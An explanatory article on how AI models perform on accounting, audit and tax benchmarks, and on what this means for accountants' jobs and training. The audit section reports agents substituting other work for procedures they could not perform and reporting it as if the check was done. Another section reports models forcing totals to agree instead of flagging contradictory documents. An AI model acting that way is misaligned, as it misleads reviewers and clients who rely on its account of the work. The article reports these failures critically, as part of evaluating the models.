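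Accumulated errors alone could produce much of the divergence. A model that added a 1% error every month, always in the same direction, would be about 12% off after a year. Real errors partly cancel, though, so the models probably also made bigger mistakes as their records became less reliable. Public Accountant reports that the models became confused and gave up on correcting the books.

Models have improved a lot since then, as their scores on Mercor's study tasks show. But the study tasks and most newer benchmarks consist of separate jobs, so a mistake in one doesn't carry over to the next. They don't show whether a 2026 model could keep the roaster's books accurate from January through December.

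### Right entries, wrong totals

Models can also make mistakes within a single accounting period. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the invoices, bank statements, contracts and opening balances of made-up businesses. The models had to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one and produce a balance sheet, which lists what a company owns and owes. No model got the balance sheet exactly right more than 46% of the time.

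The models were often better at recording entries than at adding them up. The researchers ran each model's entries through ledger software and compared the resulting balance sheet with the correct one. DeepSeek Chat's own balance sheets were right 6.7% of the time, while those the software built from its entries were right 47.3% of the time. Three other models had gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points. This weakness matters little to a company that lets accounting software add up the entries.

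Wrong citations are harder to fix. Gemini 3 Flash, the model Tumpati and colleagues studied most closely, cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries where it chose the right accounts and amount. Telling it more firmly to cite carefully barely helped. Anyone checking those entries would have to find the right documents themselves.

The researchers also told models how far their totals disagreed with their own entries and gave them one chance to revise. The share of exact balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 points. But in 230 of the 710 cases the documents contradict one another, and the model should report the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet. With the feedback, the share of these contradictions that smaller models recognised fell by 13 to 52 points. Presumably a model told that its totals are wrong concentrates on making them agree, even when the documents conflict.

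The six models included GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting and several small models, so today's best would probably beat 46%.

### Audit workpapers

Mercor's tests leave out auditing, which means independently checking a company's accounts against evidence. FinancialAuditBench, which Huang and colleagues published in September 2026, covers part of it. An AI agent receives an average of 179 files from an invented manufacturer or staffing firm, along with one workpaper to complete. A workpaper is a spreadsheet in which auditors record what they checked, their evidence and their conclusions. The workpaper's template lists the procedures to follow, so the agent doesn't have to plan the audit.

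Licensed auditors prepared or reviewed the answers. Each workpaper has about ten graded checks, and it passes only if it meets all of them. There are 45 workpapers of eight kinds, and eleven models attempted each one eight times:

| Workpaper | Estimated time for an auditor | Median time for an agent | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal-entry completeness | 2–4 hours | 7 minutes | 94.5% |
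| Accounts payable (bills the company owes) | 4–6 hours | 9 minutes | 68.2% |
| Cash | 3–5 hours | 8 minutes | 56.1% |
| Fixed assets | 2–4 hours | 8 minutes | 54.2% |
| Debt | 3–5 hours | 8 minutes | 52.1% |
| Journal-entry risk testing | 6–10 hours | 12 minutes | 16.9% |
| Revenue | 8–12 hours | 10 minutes | 7.6% |
| Accounts receivable (money customers owe) | 6–10 hours | 12 minutes | 4.2% |

The three workpapers that take auditors longest are also the three that models nearly always fail. An agent finishes the receivables workpaper 30 to 50 times faster than an auditor, but someone then has to find its mistakes. The auditors' times are rough estimates based on how long they took to complete benchmark workpapers without AI. These estimates exclude senior review and any corrections that follow.

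The agents' times also depend on being able to open and edit files directly. When GPT-6 Astra had to work mainly with a mouse and keyboard, as it might with an audit firm's own software, it spent 283 minutes on eight workpapers, compared with 65 minutes for an agent that could run commands. GPT-6 Astra passed half of the workpapers, about the same as before.

A failed workpaper is usually mostly right. Claude Opus 5.5 met 89% of the checks on receivables and 96% overall. If a workpaper had to meet ten independent checks, a model that met each one 95.8% of the time would pass 0.958¹⁰ ≈ 65% of workpapers. Opus 5.5 passed 69%. It passed only 44% of workpapers on all eight attempts, so a firm couldn't rely on it to repeat a good result.

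Most of these scores were measured at medium reasoning effort, which understates what the models can do. GPT-6 Astra passed 44% of workpapers at medium effort and 71% at maximum, slightly above Opus 5.5's score at medium. The cost rose from $2.96 to $8.27 per workpaper and the time from 8 to 25 minutes. At median pay, $8.27 pays for only about 12 minutes of an accountant's time, so an audit firm would have little reason to choose the cheaper setting.

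Auditors who examined the failures found that agents sometimes stopped at the most obvious document, or changed one figure without updating the totals that used it. Others relied on reports that the client had prepared when a bank statement, which is stronger evidence, was available. Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that a café owed the coffee roaster $2,000 in December. If the café paid in January, the payment should appear on the roaster's bank statement. The roaster's own list of receipts is weaker evidence, because a company that invented the debt could also invent the payment.

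Agents also tended to substitute other work for procedures they couldn't perform. One standard audit procedure is to look for events after the end of the year that affect the accounts. When the files contained no records for the later period, some agents examined transactions from the year being audited and reported the results, when they should have written that they couldn't perform the procedure. This is a particularly bad mistake in an audit, because a reader of the workpaper would think that somebody had done the check.

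### Can a second model catch the mistakes?

Human review makes up most of the cost of using a model, so a company might want another model to do the review. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving ten models the same 45 workpapers, each completed by a randomly chosen model, and asking them to correct any errors. Thirteen workpapers were already good enough to pass.

| Reviewing model | Workpapers that passed after review, out of 45 |
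|---|---|
| No review | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Grok 4.6 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28 |

When 32 workpapers needed fixing, a review by Opus 5.5 raised the number that passed by 15, and it would cost far less than a human reviewer. But 17 workpapers still contained errors after its review, and some workpapers were worse after being reviewed.

The four strongest models that took both tests all had higher pass rates when they did the workpapers themselves than when they reviewed existing ones. GPT-6 Astra's rates were 44% and 33%. Each model reviewed each workpaper only once, so chance may explain some of the difference. Still, a firm with Opus 5.5 would probably get better results by having it do the original work than by having it repair a weaker model's.

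The agents' work was also hard for people to check. The agents explained at length how they reached an answer, often in sentence fragments, but left unclear what the evidence meant. Huang and colleagues expect that checking such explanations will take up some of the time that agents save.

### The deadline nobody asked about

Tax advice often depends on facts that clients don't know are important. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests this with 50 client situations, which range from individual returns to estates, partnerships and corporate deals. A typical one comes with about 30 files. In one case, the owner of a company that services industrial silos assumes the business operates only in Alabama, but a dispatch log shows crews working in five states, any of which might tax it.

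In another, a woman called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Both dates satisfy that rule, and OpenAI's Astra model got this right.

But if the sale slipped to 1 October 2027, the five years would begin on 1 October 2022, and only about 23 months of Anna's time in the condo would count, so she would lose the exclusion. Astra didn't mention this deadline in any of five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned it every time.

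Astra answered the question Anna asked, and its advice would have done no harm if the sale had gone to plan, because January 2027 is seven months before the deadline. But property sales often run late, so a good adviser would include the warning, which takes one sentence.

Opus 5.5 also had failures. It told a separating couple that they weren't legally married, which Surge AI describes as an unverified assumption, and based its advice about their retirement accounts on that.

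An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of a task's criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led at the end of October with a pass rate of 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. If each model made five attempts at every task, as in Anna's case, these rates equal 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, and differences that small are almost no evidence of which model is best.

The same models score much higher on other tax tests. Fable 5.1 leads Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, which covers corporate tax research, with 77.6%. When DAPLab at Columbia University tested agents on preparing tax returns, Fable 5.1 scored 81.8% and 91.9% on two measures of accuracy. Strict grading alone could explain much of the gap. If a task has 20 independent criteria, a model can miss at most one and still pass at the 95% threshold. A model that meets 82% of criteria will do that only about 10% of the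 time, so a pass rate of 10.8% is compatible with answers that are mostly right.

DAPLab also found that stronger models make most of their remaining errors on a few issues. Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was more than five times its average. If that pattern holds for real returns, a reviewer could save time by checking those issues first.

Like Mercor, Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, and it also promotes its work on training an NVIDIA model. It therefore shares Mercor's interest in low scores. That interest may have influenced the choice of a 95% threshold, though the threshold is reasonable for a tax return.

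### Tests that people also took

GDPval, the set of professional tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues used to calculate the cost of expert review, has the most direct comparison between models' work and human work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created tasks from their own jobs and supplied their own finished work. Other experts from the same occupation then compared that work with a model's version, with neither labeled. Graders could sometimes still guess which was which, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

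In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. In April 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 on Patwardhan and colleagues' benchmark, presumably also counting ties. That score covers all 44 occupations together, including accountants and auditors. Patwardhan and colleagues show the 2025 results by occupation only in a chart. Even an exact figure for accountants would be unreliable, because the public set has only five tasks per occupation. Three graders each judged three attempts per task, so the 45 comparisons for each model cover only those five tasks.

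A win also doesn't mean the work was correct. If the roaster's accountant and a model both missed the 200 kg of unlogged beans, the model could win with a clearer table. Graders' preferences vary too, and two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons.

Digits, which sells accounting software, compared models with people on a simpler job with clearer answers. They sorted 2,000 transactions from four businesses into categories, for example by deciding whether a payment to a hardware shop was for repairs or equipment. According to Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, five general-purpose models did better than outsourced accountants, which hadn't happened in the company's earlier tests. The best model got 81% right, or 87% with extra tools and instructions. In 2025, none of the 19 models Digits tested reached 70%, though on a different set of transactions.

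The accountants scored below the five best models, so they must have put at least one transaction in five into a category that a panel of professional accountants considered wrong. This fits Mercor's finding that accountants make many mistakes in the books of companies they don't know. But Digits also has an interest in the result. Its product scored 97.8%, and Digits uses the announcement to argue that firms should buy accounting software rather than a general-purpose model.

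### Clear requests, judgement and complete accuracy

| Work | What counts as success | Best general-purpose model | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of Japan's CPA exam | Share of questions right | 97% | Official answer key |
| A year of one company's books (2025) | Closeness to CPAs' balances | Within 1% at first, over 15% out later | CPAs' books served as the answer key |
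| Balance sheets from source documents | Every figure right | 46% | Finance professionals checked the answers |
| Audit workpapers | Every check met | 71% | Estimated times, but no accuracy score |
| Clients' tax situations | At least 95% of criteria met | 11% | Tax experts wrote and checked the tasks |
| Professional tasks in 44 occupations | Experts prefer the model's work or call it a tie | 85% | Experts' own work on the same tasks |
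| Sorting transactions | Right category | 81%, or 87% with extra tools | Outsourced accountants, below 81% |

Given these results, Claude's perfect score in Mercor's study is less surprising, because the study's tasks were clearly specified and fairly short. In GDPval, models won most often on tasks that take an expert under two hours, and less often as tasks got longer. The audit workpaper results follow the same pattern.

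Models also do better when requests are clear. Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the context. Newer models may handle vague requests better, but the low scores on client tax work suggest they still struggle when nobody tells them what matters.

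Mercor's tasks also have hidden requirements, but these affect figures that the accountant has to report anyway. The roaster's 200 kg of beans, for example, change the cost and stock figures that belong in the table. Anna's deadline doesn't affect the comparison she asked for, so an adviser has to realise that it matters and decide to mention it. A model could therefore become extremely good at searching a company's files without becoming a good adviser, and Claude's 100% is evidence only of how well it searches.

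The low scores under strict grading are harder to interpret because the strictly graded tests have no human scores for comparison. GDPval and Digits have human baselines, but neither measures how often a person gets a whole set of month-end accounts right. Among these tests, the closest to such a baseline is the performance of Mercor's twelve accountants. Their best attempts reached about 90%, so all of them would have failed under Surge AI's 95% rule. Tax professionals with a few hours for each of the 50 clients might do much better, or they might also score below 10.8%.

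## What does the result mean for accountants' work and jobs?

Barton expects substantial changes and productivity gains in accounting over the next few years, even if models stopped improving today. Barton also writes that accountants aren't fully replaceable, because the study tested the skills that models are best at and left out less structured work such as dealing with clients.

Both statements can be true, but together they are less reassuring than the second alone. Suppose three accountants share the work of closing a company's books, and a model takes over a third of each one's work. The model can't replace any of them, since each still does things it can't, but the company could now manage with two accountants.

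Mercor considered not publishing the study for fear of misinterpretation, yet the summary line on its own page is easy to misinterpret. The line describes a test of 12 licensed CPAs against frontier AI "on APEX-Accounting tasks", but omits that the tasks were simplified and leaves out the warning about replacing accountants. Anyone who reads only that line could conclude that models have mastered the full benchmark, on which Claude Opus 5 had just scored 54.5%.

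Accountants were debating AI's effect on jobs before the study came out. In February 2026, the New Jersey Society of CPAs warned in *How AI Can Impact and Support Your Accounting Career* that people in some roles may be at greater risk of losing their jobs if they don't learn new skills. It also cited research in which AI added to accountants' expertise instead of replacing it.

### Accountants who already use AI

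That research is *Human + AI in Accounting*, a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Accounting Research* by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized companies.

The surveys took place in November 2024 and March 2025. Almost all the accountants either worked for the researchers' partner firm or used its software, according to the economics blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025). The software sorts transactions, summarises contracts and flags anomalies, which is a much smaller job than closing the books. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that about 10% of the accountants used AI in their daily routines and another 10% had never tried it.

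| AI users compared with non-users | Qualification |
|---|---|
| 55% more clients a week | No significant difference in the number of different clients overall |
| 21% more billable hours | Accountants reported their own hours for three weeks |
| 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry | Applies to extensive users; about 3.5 hours in a 40-hour week |
| Month closed 7.5 days sooner | The average close took about 21.6 days |
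| 12% more accounts used to sort transactions | Measures detail, which is different from accuracy |

The first qualification, from CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025), is that the 55% figure counts the clients an accountant supports in a week, not all the clients they have. Suppose two accountants each have 20 clients. If one works on ten of them in a typical week and the other, who uses AI, works on 15 or 16, the second supports about 55% more clients a week.

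All five comparisons are correlations. Choi and Xie point out in their registration of the study that the firms chose to use AI. A well-organised firm might adopt new software early and also close its books quickly, as it would have done without the software. The researchers therefore planned an experiment that would randomly select which accountants got AI. In a pilot, those who got it categorised transactions faster and more accurately. That is good evidence that AI helps with categorisation, but it can't show that AI caused the faster close or the extra billable hours.

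The 7.5 days are also elapsed time, so they don't mean that each accountant saved 7.5 days of work. The coffee roaster's accountant may spend much of early October waiting for bank statements and the owners' answers. Opus 5 can finish a reconciliation in under ten minutes, but it can't start before the statement arrives.

More experienced accountants relied on the software more for sorting transactions and less for accruals, and they stepped in more often when it reported low confidence. Murray (2025) explains in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* that junior staff were more likely to accept an answer the software had marked as uncertain, and that they gained less from using it.

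This doesn't necessarily contradict Mercor's study, in which accountants with years of experience did far worse than a model alone. The software of 2024 and 2025 made mistakes that an experienced person could catch. If a model always gets a task right, overruling it can only do harm. Experience will therefore be worth most on the kinds of work that models still get wrong.

The survey also gives some support to Barton's claim about frozen progress. If only one accountant in ten was using AI every day, and it really made them more productive, the profession could gain a lot just from the others catching up.

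### Are companies hiring fewer accountants?

Choi and Xie studied people who already had accounting jobs, so their results provide little evidence of how many accountants companies will want. A University of North Carolina study addresses that question more directly. Daniela De la Parra, John Gallemore, Stephen Glaeser and Jens Böke examined more than 76 million job postings from about 6,800 public companies between 2014 and 2023. They measured investment in AI by counting "AI specialists", people who combine AI skills with accounting work.

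UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the accounting profession* reports that each such specialist hired was associated with about five fewer job postings that required accounting skills and about two fewer for traditional roles such as auditor or tax specialist. Companies that used more AI in accounting also filed their annual reports about five days sooner, and a typical firm's audit costs were roughly $425,000 lower. The researchers found no meaningful change in how often companies had to correct published accounts.

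These are also correlations. A company that outsources its bookkeeping might advertise for fewer accountants and hire a specialist to automate the remaining work, while the outside firm hires more accountants. AI roles made up fewer than 3% of postings in each area of accounting, so the effect on the whole profession has been limited so far. The data cover older kinds of machine learning, before any model could do a month-end task on its own.

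A study by Ramp and the workforce-data company Revelio Labs seems to point the other way. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *Research Suggests Jobs May be Safer at Companies that Embrace AI* that the study covers nearly 22,000 US companies from January 2021 to February 2026. Companies that spent more on AI increased their headcount by an average of 10.2% in the two years after introducing it, and the third that spent the most per employee expanded entry-level hiring by 12%. In *Is AI Cutting Accounting Jobs?*, the accounting podcaster Blake Oliver uses these figures to argue that firms are wrong to cut junior jobs.

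The figures only weakly support that advice. Growing companies have more money for both software and staff, so growth could explain both the AI spending and the hiring. Ramp also sells AI agents to accountants. Most importantly, the headcount includes all employees, so it can rise when a company hires 20 salespeople, even if the company needs one fewer accountant.

In CPA Trendlines' *CPAs Not Wanted*, accounting firms add 3,930 accountants and auditors, but 14,710 software developers, data scientists and technology managers. They also add roughly three sales jobs for every accountant. Over the same period, they cut 6,840 tax preparers (8.6%) and 3,670 bookkeeping and accounting clerks (3.6%).

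The US government's projections have a similar split:

| Occupation | Projected change in jobs | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | −85,600 (−6%) | 2025–35 |
| Accountants and auditors | +72,800 (+5%) | 2024–34 |
| All occupations | +5.9 million (+3.5%) | 2025–35 |

The forecast for clerks comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, updated in August 2026. The bureau attributes the decline to software that lets fewer people do the same work. Clerks post transactions and reconcile records, so their duties overlap heavily with the tasks in Mercor's study. The bureau still expects about 144,100 openings for clerks a year, all to replace people who retire or change occupation. The projection for accountants comes from the bureau's previous edition, so the two rows aren't strictly comparable.

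*AI tools reshaping accounting careers* (2026), from Wisconsin's CPA institute (WICPA), cites a Stanford study which found that early-career positions in fields exposed to AI have fallen by 13% since 2022. The institute singles out accounting, but the 13% covers all the exposed fields, so the drop in accounting alone could be larger or smaller.

Graduate employment in accounting still seems strong, according to an educator quoted by Fortune (2026). That doesn't necessarily mean demand is strong, because there are fewer graduates to hire. About 55,000 people finished accounting degrees in the 2023–24 academic year, after falls of 7.4%, 9.6% and 6.6% in three consecutive years, or 22% in total. Even if employers had wanted 15% fewer juniors over those years, graduates would have found it easier to get a job. The shortage may not last, since enrolment rose by almost 7% in 2025, to 313,397 students.

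### Who trains the seniors?

Junior accountants do most of the work that AI models do best. Mercor's *AI in accounting* describes AI as most reliable at bookkeeping, including reconciling bank balances and sorting transactions, which used to take junior staff many hours. Gallemore, one of the North Carolina researchers, says a company that once needed 10 or 20 junior accountants may need only two to oversee the process.

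The objection is that juniors learn by doing this work. A senior accountant at the coffee roaster might doubt a $1,300 estimate for electricity because she once booked a bad estimate herself and had to correct it a month later. Financial Accountant's *How AI may create a new accounting generation gap* (2025) argues more generally that AI can replace what people learn from books but complements what they learn from experience. Firms will then want experienced accountants more and beginners less, even though every experienced accountant starts as a beginner.

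Individual firms have little reason to train juniors by paying them to do work that a model could do. The firm bears the whole cost of the training, and a competitor can hire the juniors once they are useful. Every firm might prefer to recruit trained seniors instead, and in ten years there might not be enough of them.

AI may still help beginners catch up. Public Accountant's *Why AI loves experienced accountants* mentions a study by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues in which AI helped the least experienced workers most. Choi and Xie found the opposite among accountants. Both results could be right, since beginners gain a lot from good suggestions but lose more than experts do from bad ones. If so, more accurate models would narrow the gap between juniors and seniors, at least on routine work.

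Another reply is that years of reconciliations were never a very efficient way to teach judgement. In most real reconciliations the figures match, so a junior might wait months to see an interesting error. A firm could instead give juniors old files containing known mistakes, let them work without AI, and show them what they missed. Mercor's tasks, with their planted traps and detailed rubrics, would make good exercises. But this training costs money and produces nothing a client would pay for, so firms would still have an incentive to let somebody else do it.

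Oliver proposes that firms hire juniors to review AI's work under the supervision of experienced staff. This would keep juniors employed, but the evidence on how well they would do it is discouraging. Choi and Xie's junior accountants tended to accept answers that the software had marked as doubtful. Mercor's participants, who were well past their first year, met only about 37% of the criteria when they did the work themselves. A reviewer who can't find the missing 200 kg of beans is unlikely to notice that a model didn't find it either.

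Young people seem less worried than this argument suggests they should be. Intuit, which sells the accounting software QuickBooks, commissioned a survey of 1,003 people aged 18 to 24 in the UK in June 2026. Umesh (2026) reports in *AI leadership helps employers attract junior accountants, Intuit study* that 91% expected AI to improve their career prospects. Only 20% named work experience as their main preparation for using AI, and Intuit classed 23% as confident users who tend to underestimate the risks.

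### Somebody has to answer for the accounts

A company can't hold a model responsible for a mistake. When AI proposes a journal entry or completes a reconciliation, somebody must be able to show which data and rules it used, which controls applied and who approved the result, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Why Generic AI Still Falls Short in Accounting*. Compared with bookkeeping, Mercor recommends more human oversight for audit, tax and compliance, because mistakes in those areas can have legal consequences. The law also reserves audits for CPAs.

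This argument applies much more to the people who sign the work than to the people who prepare it. A partner in an audit firm already takes responsibility for workpapers that other people completed. If a model completes them, the firm still needs the partner's signature but may need fewer assistants. The coffee roaster's monthly close doesn't legally require a licensed accountant, so the owners can decide how much checking they want.

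The number of signers a company needs depends on how much work one person can responsibly review. Oliver cites figures from Sage, another seller of accounting software, in which nearly half of finance professionals spend more than 15 hours a week checking AI's work, and 19% spend more than 30. Fifteen hours is about four times the 3.5 hours that Choi and Xie's extensive users saved on data entry. The two groups used different tools, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but the comparison shows how review could absorb the time that AI saves.

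Oliver concludes that the bottleneck has moved from preparing accounts to reviewing them, and that the profession doesn't have enough experienced reviewers. This is plausible for now, but it would be a risky basis for planning a 40-year career, because reviewers will need less time for each task as models become more reliable and produce clearer records of their work.

### Could cheaper accounting create more demand?

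When a service gets cheaper, customers may buy more of it, sometimes enough to keep everyone who provides it employed. In *Why AI could make this the best time to be a CPA*, Shinar (2026) expects AI to give accounting firms extra capacity and thinks the next few years will separate the firms that use it to grow from the rest.

The growth would have to be large. If a firm's ten accountants look after 100 small companies and AI lets each look after 55% more, the firm needs only six or seven of them for its existing clients. To keep all ten busy, it has to find another 55 companies or sell much more work to the 100 it already has.

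Choi and Xie's results fit the second possibility slightly better. AI users didn't have significantly more clients overall, but they billed 21% more hours and worked with 55% more clients in any given week. They may have been selling more frequent contact and advice to the same companies. Hours per client in a given week would still have fallen by about 22% (1.21 ÷ 1.55 ≈ 0.78), which is the relevant figure if clients don't want extra contact.

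Demand probably has the most room to grow among small businesses. The coffee roaster might have closed its books only quarterly if a monthly close had cost twice as much, and many businesses that size must be making that choice now. But a public company needs one annual audit whatever it costs. The companies in the North Carolina study that used more AI had lower audit costs, which suggests they kept much of the saving.

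The extra demand would be for cheap bookkeeping, and it would exist only because the bookkeeping needs so little human time, so it may create few jobs for juniors. Growth in advisory work would create more jobs per dollar of revenue, but mostly for people with enough experience to give advice. Gallemore expects fewer accountants overall and expects those who remain to be more productive.

### Why national productivity has barely moved

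Barton calls it a "trillion-dollar paradox" that benchmark scores have soared while AI has barely raised US productivity growth.

Accounting alone couldn't have added much. The United States has about 1.58 million accountants and auditors and 1.53 million bookkeeping and accounting clerks, out of 170.3 million jobs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). That is 1.83% of all jobs. If AI saved every one of them 8.5% of their time, the saving would be about 0.16% of the country's working time:

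0.0183 × 0.085 ≈ 0.0016

If one in ten used AI daily, as in Choi and Xie's survey, the saving would be closer to 0.016%. Even if AI halved the work in both occupations over ten years, the saving would average less than 0.1% of national working time a year, which would be very hard to detect in the statistics. So the paradox could persist even if Barton is right about large productivity gains in accounting.

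Benchmarks also test only a small part of what people do at work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to the US government's list of occupations and tasks. The benchmarks cover 208 of 923 occupations and 924 of 18,797 tasks (about 5% of tasks). A rising score on the tested tasks isn't evidence that models can do the others, though they may well be able to do many of them.

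The accountants scored 37% on Mercor's tasks, but accountants who would do about as badly presumably close many companies' books every month, with colleagues and reviewers to catch their mistakes. Raising the score from 37% to 100% therefore wouldn't make the accounts almost three times as valuable. The company would save hours and avoid errors that its other checks would have missed. Those benefits could be valuable but may equal only a small fraction of the company's costs.

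Timing probably matters too, since no model beat the average accountant on the study's tasks until spring 2025. Most of the productivity data that puzzles economists comes from years when companies couldn't have handed this work to a model. Companies that can do so now still have to connect the model to their files and decide who checks the results.

Some of the gains may never show up clearly in productivity statistics. The AI users in Choi and Xie's study spent less time on data entry and more on talking with clients and checking quality. If clients pay more for that, or run their businesses better because of it, measured output rises. If the coffee roaster's owners get their September figures a week earlier for the same fee, they are better off, but the statistics may not change.
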